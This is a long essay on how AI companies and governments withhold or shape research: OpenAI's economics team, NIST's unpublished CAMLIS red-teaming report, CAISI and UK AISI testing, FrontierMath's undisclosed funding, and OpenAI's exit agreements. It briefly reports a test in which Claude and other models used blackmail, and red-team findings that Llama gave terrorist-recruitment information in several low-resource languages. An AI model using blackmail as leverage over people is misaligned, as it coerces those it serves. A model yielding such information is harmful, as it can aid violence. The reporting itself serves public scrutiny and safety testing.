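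Part of the problem may be who the team reports to. Until late 2024 it belonged to a group under Miles Brundage that advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for much more capable AI. When OpenAI broke up that group, the economists moved under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who was known as an expert in damage control from his work for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase. Lehane's job is to manage the company's relations with governments and the public, and bad news about employment makes that harder, but the reporting line doesn't prove that he interfered with any paper.

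OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji and that this work covered disruption as well as benefits. That may well be true, but a team can grow and still avoid certain subjects. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded more directly in an internal message. He wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a company that puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

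One former OpenAI policy researcher had already said that it had become much harder to publish a paper about a problem without also offering a solution. Strictly requiring solutions would hold back the findings that most need outside attention, those that nobody inside the company knows how to address.

Brundage had complained of publishing limits when he left OpenAI in October 2024. Press accounts treat this as an early sign of the same trouble, but his own explanation was milder. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that he struggled to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, and had helped write several versions of the company's policy. He also left because he wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he came to do, and he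 could not say which reason mattered most.

The case against OpenAI therefore rests on a farewell message and anonymous sources. Their anonymity is understandable, because until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. But neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI blocked. The Synthroid dispute was easier to judge because a complete paper existed and outsiders could eventually read it.

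### What OpenAI's economists have published since

The team's publications after WIRED's report give some evidence of how far any reluctance went. The most relevant, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), appeared in April. It sorts 921 occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person must still be involved (for instance, because the law requires it), and whether lower prices would increase demand enough to keep the same number of workers busy.

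The report puts 18% of American jobs at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. A further 24% may shrink in number, although people will still be needed to do the work. Another 12% could grow, and 46% should see less immediate change. The first two groups make up about 62 million of the roughly 148 million jobs the report covers. The publication of these figures suggests that the company was not determined to hide all bad news about employment.

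The presentation was milder than the numbers. The report says its categories "are not job-loss forecasts", and the coverage ran under the headline *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (Axios, 2026). Reassuringly, unemployment had risen less among workers in the highest-risk jobs than among those facing the least change. AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in those jobs, but workers were using it for less than a quarter of that. This could mean the danger is exaggerated or that most of the disruption is still to come. Two of the three inputs are also uncertain, because Richmond had GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, judge how necessary people were in each occupation and how demand would respond to lower prices. He calls the demand estimates rough indicators.

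Later reports have focused more on how people use OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes staff using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. It appears on the company's website under "Global Affairs", as does the announcement of the jobs report. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests per business user to the company's most capable models had grown 3.5-fold since April, while all requests had grown 1.4-fold. These are legitimate subjects for an economist, and OpenAI has data on them that nobody else has, but almost any result is good for its sales.

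OpenAI has offered some of that data to outsiders. In June 2026 it launched the Economic Research Exchange, whose questions include which occupations are losing work to AI and who is failing to benefit. OpenAI (2026) promised each chosen project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but to publish they must go through an "agreed OpenAI review path" intended to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

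The first three aims are unremarkable, but a sponsor could use the fourth to demand almost any change of emphasis. The call for proposals doesn't say whether OpenAI can refuse permission or how long its review may take, and it leaves the binding terms to a later contract. The University of California's rules gave drug companies 30 days to comment and no veto. An economist considering applying would want the same limits in writing.

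### How much safety research comes from companies

These disputes matter more because the companies produce a substantial share of the field's research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured that share in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, a broad category that ranges from training methods to bias in products already on sale. Of these, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

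Each institution received credit for a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so that no paper was counted twice. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this measure, the universities published 3,578 generative AI papers and the companies 1,527, but company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

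Citations measure attention, and papers about famous products attract it regardless of merit. Still, the companies seem to have considerable influence over which safety questions other researchers study. If their reviewers discourage a subject, the effect probably reaches well beyond their own staff.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. These words appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in everyday use, but the breakdown is less one-sided. Each percentage below is their count divided by the group's total output.

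| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Companies wrote proportionally much less than universities about misinformation and medicine, but twice as much about hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. Hallucinations are an embarrassing fault in the companies' products, and customers want them fixed. The two groups wrote equally little about persuasion and flattery, and no paper in either group covered addiction to chatbots or users' relationships with them. Commercial pressure can't be the whole reason companies neglected these subjects if academics neglected them too, although academics also lack the chat logs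 they would need to study them. These numbers are small and could change a good deal with a different list of search words.

The study also found signs that AI research as a whole declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The decline is equally consistent with the stricter rules reported a year later and with researchers working on Gemini instead of writing papers. The study did not count system cards, so it misses some test results that companies made public.

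Strauss and colleagues propose regular access to records of how deployed systems behave, so that outsiders depend less on the companies. Academics would get limited samples with personal details protected, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies have so far offered a different kind of access. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access for 100,000 academics but did not include the training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that people who study AI itself had asked for, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping the weights private helps prevent misuse.

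### How much stays unpublished

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much safety research the companies leave unpublished. The closest is a remark by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year. He wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should do more to release it. He was also impressed by how many people were doing this work, mostly on practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons.

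Accounts from other staff are mixed. A former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, said the team had mostly been free to publish. A prominent Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A lead researcher there said much the same in 2025. These accounts are few and mostly anonymous, and current employees have reason to speak well of their company.

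Most unpublished work probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons. Turning an internal result into a paper can take months, and a team that has fixed one fault usually has another to fix. Many results are also too minor to interest anyone else. But lack of time can't explain why managers would ask authors to withdraw or rewrite a paper they had already finished.

Competition helps explain why companies withhold safety research, because safety methods can be commercially valuable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began as a way to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found in *My Precious Crash Data* that self-driving car companies withhold crash data partly because they regard safety knowledge as an advantage over rivals. Such an advantage is a reason to keep a remedy secret, though not a failed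 test, and the secrecy may leave other companies' customers in danger.

The concern about hazardous detail in the bird flu papers does not apply to research into jobs or biased search results. Quality control could justify review in any of the cases, and Google cited it against Gebru's paper. That argument is more convincing when reviewers are as strict with papers favorable to the company as with critical ones, which outsiders could check only by seeing both kinds.

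Companies can also fear an unfair reaction to honest findings. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude had used blackmail in a contrived test, much of the press coverage treated this as a defect specific to Claude. Anthropic then ran similar tests on other developers' models and found that many of them also used blackmail. A company that saw this happen might well keep its next such result internal, even if it only wanted to avoid being misunderstood.

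The number of papers a company publishes doesn't show whether its other studies went unpublished for lack of time or because reviewers were protecting the company. A company that completes 25 safety studies and publishes 20 looks as open from outside as one that completes 200 and publishes 20. Even knowing the totals would not be enough, because the second company might simply be busy. An outsider would have to compare the results of the published and unpublished studies. Unfavorable results should be about as common in both groups if time is the main obstacle, and more common in the unpublished studies if reviewers are protecting the company. Turner's team could make this comparison for antidepressants by using the FDA's files. A register of AI companies' safety studies, open to an independent auditor, would allow the same comparison.

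## The US government's unpublished report on testing AI systems

Governments also sometimes leave studies unpublished. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, supported an exercise in which outsiders attacked four companies' AI systems. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but the report on their work was never published.

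### How the exercise worked

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. That autumn NIST was piloting a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran an online red-teaming contest as part of it. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people did, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a short paper by the organisers and others. The contestants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

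The second exercise was held in person at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online contest. WIRED magazine, which broke the story in August 2025, reported about 40 participants, according to The Decoder's summary, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The targets were Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. The companies had applied to take part, and their representatives attended.

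Two teams attacked the systems through a purpose-built interface. They first tried to produce harmful behaviour in six categories of risk, then judged how useful the categories had been. The exercise was meant to assess both the products and the government's own guide to the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video), NIST's AI 600-1.

The Decoder reports that Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The participants also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report, because it doesn't show how serious the faults were or how many attacks failed.

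The four companies could start fixing the problems because their staff had been present. Other businesses that build products on Llama had no such warning. Kennedy and colleagues observe that such developers may skip thorough testing because they trust the underlying model to be safe.

### Why the report stayed unpublished

According to The Decoder, unnamed sources told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid clashing with Donald Trump's incoming administration. A participant hinted at the same reason in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, writing that "it was January 2025… draw your own conclusions".

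If they are right, nobody in the new administration needed to order the report withheld. Officials only had to guess what their next superiors would dislike, so there would be no written order for a journalist to find. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government now cared mainly about AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. People who took part in the tests would not necessarily know how officials made the decision, so these theories are weaker evidence than a document or a named official's account would be.

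The change of president may explain only part of why the report went unpublished. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, and compared the situation to the past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If NIST struggled to release these reports even in a friendly political climate, it would not have needed much reason to drop one in January 2025. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment, so there is no official explanation.

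The rest of the story is better documented. The organisers' paper confirms the dates, the design and the number of companies, and a participant has written publicly that the report existed but was never published. The paper attributes the CAMLIS exercise to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although it thanks colleagues at NIST, and it calls the results scientifically significant without giving any. It does name the Singaporean agency that ran a similar exercise with Humane Intelligence, and thanks five of the agency's staff. Almost everything the public knows about the American findings therefore comes from WIRED's reporting.

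NIST did publish a report on the ARIA pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). It had evidently not abandoned the whole programme, which makes a general political ban on such research less likely. The CAMLIS study was more awkward to release than a pilot about spoilers and travel plans, because it exposed faults in four companies' products and in NIST's own guidance. NIST could have been cautious for these ordinary bureaucratic reasons as well as the political one.

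There was also a reasonable safety argument for keeping some of the report private, much like the one for cutting the methods from the bird flu papers. That argument would have justified removing the successful prompts, at least until the companies had fixed the faults, but not withholding the number of successful attacks, the kinds of failure or the criticism of AI 600-1.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for much the same kind of testing. It also called for revising NIST's risk framework, including removing terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change". NIST therefore had to revise its guidance while a study describing which parts testers had found unusable remained unpublished. Companies and academics with an interest in the revision could not read the study.

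### What the American testing centre publishes

NIST also houses the main American office for testing frontier models, which was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

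The office signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Government staff can test models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Edwards mentions no right to publish the results.

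The office's best-known public assessments cover a much narrower range. They concern Chinese models, beginning with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Later ones covered Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier. American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. The office once shared more about American models. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

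Readers of the public assessments learn far more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models most Americans use. The obvious explanation is political, since a report that Chinese models are weaker and less secure suits a government that wants American companies to dominate. A more practical explanation is that CAISI can test DeepSeek's models without the developer's consent, because anyone can download them, but could lose early access to an American company's next model if it published an embarrassing report on that company.

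In June 2026 even these assessments stopped. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to halt publication while the government carried out a new executive order. It also reports that the White House had told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements. Both claims come from unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the administration was working closely together, but her quoted statement did not address the halt.

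CAISI continued to test models internally. That November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the office had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. But later that month CAISI released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users. Such guidance helps other testers but doesn't show how a particular model performed.

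The security case for the halt is stronger than any security case for withholding the CAMLIS report. Some of the newest models could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed account of what they do well might guide an attacker. But the government was also keeping its testing rules secret. The executive order, signed on 2 June, asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. By August the White House had reportedly finished the framework for testing these models but had not said what it contained, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The framework was still secret in October, according to Gold (2026), *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

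This secrecy matters because the government was already restricting models. It had forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Five senators complained of a "black-box" process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the emerging system a "de facto licensing regime" in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In the same article, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants more oversight, argued that the work belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Thierer and Trahan disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but neither can check whether a restriction followed from the test results.

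### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with much more money and more than three times the staff. AP puts CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI, a smaller gap because it counts a loan that brings the American total to about $15 million for 2026. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

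It has continued to publish findings under its own name. In 2026 it found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*. It also tested the cyber skills of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with CAISI, and NIST published the preliminary results.

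Many of the UK AISI's findings about American models reach the public through the developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or its results may have gone only to officials. System cards are a useful but limited outlet for AISI's findings because the developers write them, so readers can't tell whether AISI reported other faults that a developer left out.

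AISI has also protected companies in its own reports. When it published its first results on five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colour. The results were useful to regulators because they showed that safeguards in general were easy to defeat, but customers couldn't use them to choose between chatbots.

### Is a government tester an independent check?

A government tester does not sell the models it examines, an advantage over a developer's own safety team. It can also work with classified information that academics and private evaluators rarely see. But both institutes rely on companies for access. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and says it will establish voluntary agreements. The office therefore has to stay on good terms with the companies it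 tests, much as private evaluators do under their contracts.

Government car safety testing depends less on the manufacturer's cooperation than AI testing does. AP points out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency can get a new car from a dealer whether or not the manufacturer wants it tested. A government tester can similarly examine a released AI model as an ordinary customer, but it needs the developer's help to examine an unreleased model or remove the safeguards from a closed one.

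CAISI also depends on politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, his former employer. Two former officials told AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. AP gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have little chance of spotting one while publication is halted.

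Britain's institute has close ties to the country's leaders as well. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. These ties help its findings influence policy, and Transformer presents them as a strength. They would also make it easy for a minister to discourage a report without a formal order.

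Some American lawmakers want to write CAISI's duties into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million through the AI Security and Innovation Act. That would make the office harder to close or sideline, but it could still withhold its results. Requiring CAISI to list every model it tests, with the date, would address that more directly without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Outsiders can infer from the total of more than 40 evaluations that unpublished results exist, but not which companies' models those results concern.

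## FrontierMath: a benchmark whose funder was not disclosed

A public list of tests would still not show who paid for them. In November 2024 the non-profit research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models) of very hard mathematics problems. Six weeks later OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch revealed only after that announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, and the public learned a month later that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

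### Why the problems are secret

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve, according to the launch announcement by Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), *FrontierMath*. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, such as a large whole number, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models Epoch tested at the time could solve more than 2% of the problems.

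Epoch published only a few sample problems, because a model trained on a problem and its solution can repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Contributors therefore signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Readers can't inspect a secret test, so they have to trust the organisation that runs it. They also need to know who else has seen the questions.

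### How the agreement came out

Epoch did not mention OpenAI in the first four versions of its paper. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath's problems. The same day, Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention who owned the benchmark or who had access to the solutions.

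The LessWrong post followed in January. In it, an Epoch contractor with the username Meemi complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Carina Hong, a mathematics doctoral student, said six contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

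Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the statements and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

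This contract was much less restrictive than the one Betty Dong signed for the thyroid drug study, because it gave OpenAI no veto over results. It also allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch told some of them, without naming the company, but not systematically. The contract therefore explains why the public did not know about OpenAI, but not why many contributors did not know any AI company was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to Meemi and wrote that openness with the mathematicians should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal.

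He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several people on the forum urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders might have no way to check it.

Others pointed out that a company with the answers to a test can benefit without training on them. It can score dozens of experimental versions of a model and keep the designs that do best. One commenter thought some contributors had probably believed they were building a way to warn of dangerous AI, but had instead given OpenAI a tool for improving its models faster.

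OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether it used its access to the benchmark in training o3, according to Meyer (2025), *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The quoted words are from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who thought OpenAI had presented o3 in a way that made the company seem closer to human-level AI than it was. Besiroglu reported that OpenAI had fully supported withholding some solutions from it.

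### What the held-out problems could show

Epoch could use the 50 withheld solutions to check for memorisation. It chose the problems at random, so a model that had memorised the other solutions should do noticeably worse on these 50. A model that scores 25% on the full set through real ability should solve 12 or 13 of them. It would solve five or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a score that low would be strong evidence that something was wrong. The check can't reliably detect a small advantage. If the model's real ability were 20%, it would solve about 10 of the 50, which a model with a real ability of 25% could easily do by chance.

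It also can't rule out every use of the problems, because OpenAI still received the 50 problem statements and could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

The held-out set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate, but said "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete". In March 2025 the results on the held-out set still did not seem to be public, according to another LessWrong post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

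Epoch has since tested some systems under stricter conditions. When it tested Google's mathematics assistant, Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test (*AI co-mathematician* (2026)). This still relies on nobody looking through the company's logs afterwards. A newer method uses secure computation to hide the test questions from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff, who wrote of one such trial that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

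### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result of about 10%. There are several innocent explanations for the difference between this result and OpenAI's figure, although it looks suspicious given the secret funding.

OpenAI had used far more computing power. When it announced the score, its research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (*Nobody's Perfect*), meaning the model could do much more work on each problem before answering. Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcement had included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch's result is consistent with the lower one.

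The model had also changed between the December preview and its release. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost and speed, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation also found the released o3 considerably weaker than the preview on a different benchmark (The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*).

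Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives two more possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and check its work. It had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems probably can't explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set still contained those 45 and o3 had solved nothing else in it, the score would have been 16%.

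A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Glazer, who had the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run, described it as extremely long, with the model catching its mistakes and backtracking until it found a solution it was confident in. A model reciting memorised answers would have little need to do that. This is reasonable evidence that o3-mini's higher score was genuine, but it doesn't show how OpenAI had used the problems while developing either model.

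OpenAI's figure of 25% may well have been accurate, but it was for a system that customers could not use. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from the models.

### Errors in the secret problems

By the time Epoch launched the benchmark, it had rechecked a random sample of problems and found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026 it announced that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version appeared on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

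All the models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed broadly the same (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). The old version was therefore a fair guide to which model was best, but it underestimated how good they all were. Underestimating models is more dangerous than overestimating them for anyone watching for AI that could do research-level mathematics.

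The effect could have been large in Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. Google's assistant solved 23 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, or 48%, shortly before the correction. Epoch then corrected or removed 19 of the tier's 50 problems. If correct answers to all 19 would have been marked wrong, Google's assistant had solved at least 74% of the 31 sound problems. The real figure was probably lower, since some errors may not have affected the marking.

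Secrecy may not fully explain how long the errors lasted, because problems that Epoch had published contained mistakes too, and few people check a published problem unless they have a reason to. The first sample problem included a formula that made no sense. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that its writer spotted the error in five minutes and reported it, by which time the problem had been online for four months. Epoch corrected another public problem in January 2026, almost a year after the date on that version of the problem set, although several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

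Rival developers had such a reason. If a company's model kept disagreeing with the official answer, its staff would want to know which was right, but Epoch could not show them the problem without OpenAI's permission. So secrecy probably delayed the correction, and OpenAI's ownership made it harder for Epoch to ask outsiders for help. But Epoch's own reviewers, who could see everything, also missed the errors. An AI-assisted review on this scale might not have worked in 2024, when the best models could solve almost none of the problems.

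Glazer came to doubt that keeping the problems private was worth the trouble. He suggested collecting about 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them immediately and then publishing them. Epoch has since tried a different approach. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026, and requires a proof that a computer can verify. Because the problems had no known solutions, there was no answer key that could leak or contain errors. The drawback is that the test is extremely hard. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AI systems they tested, scored 3%.

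### What a journal would have required

Nobody has shown that Epoch or OpenAI suppressed a result. But readers who saw the score in December were not told that OpenAI owned the test, which they needed to know to judge how much the score meant. Had they known, they could have waited for Epoch's own measurement before drawing conclusions.

Epoch released its paper as a preprint, so no editor had asked about conflicts of interest, as one at a medical journal would have. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which made drug companies register their trials, also expects authors to declare who funded a study and any relevant financial ties. They must describe the sponsor's part in designing the study, handling the data and writing the report, and any restrictions on publication. Thanking a sponsor for its support would not meet that standard. A proper statement for FrontierMath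 would have said that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and had solutions that other developers did not have.

Such a rule can also help authors negotiate. If Epoch had needed a journal to accept its paper, it could have told OpenAI that the paper couldn't be published if the funding stayed secret. This only works when authors need the journal, and AI researchers can reach a large audience without one.

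The launch announcement now carries a conflict-of-interest statement with most of this information. Epoch has also promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly for its benchmarks. Later reports suggest it has applied similar standards to work for other companies. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and published all results "regardless of performance". Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states near the top that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

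These disclosures are summaries by one of the parties, so readers still can't check the exact terms, although some later contracts between AI companies and evaluators are public. The disclosures also don't make OpenAI's promise about training easier to verify.

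## What OpenAI's staff may say: exit agreements, whistleblower laws and the dismissals of 2026

The agreements OpenAI gave its departing staff were far broader than its contract with Epoch, which kept the company's name out of a benchmark announcement. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the staff agreements contained a lifetime non-disparagement clause. The agreements were also confidential, so people who had signed could not explain why they had gone quiet.

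### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, as they work there over several years. Employees normally expect to keep vested equity, but OpenAI's documents let the company cancel that of anyone who refused to sign the exit agreement or later broke it. The documents also let OpenAI decide which former employees could take part in the share sales it organised. Because the shares did not trade on a stock exchange, there was hardly any other way to sell them.

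An employee who refused OpenAI's exit agreement could lose years of pay, whereas one who refuses an ordinary severance deal gives up only the extra money offered for silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused OpenAI's agreement and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

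The day after Vox's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the cancellation clause. Vox then published company documents Altman had signed that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause.

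Even if Altman was right that the company had never used the power, the threat could have kept people quiet. A former employee with most of their savings in OpenAI equity had little reason to test whether the company would carry it out.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

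- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
- It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
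- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because in practice an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

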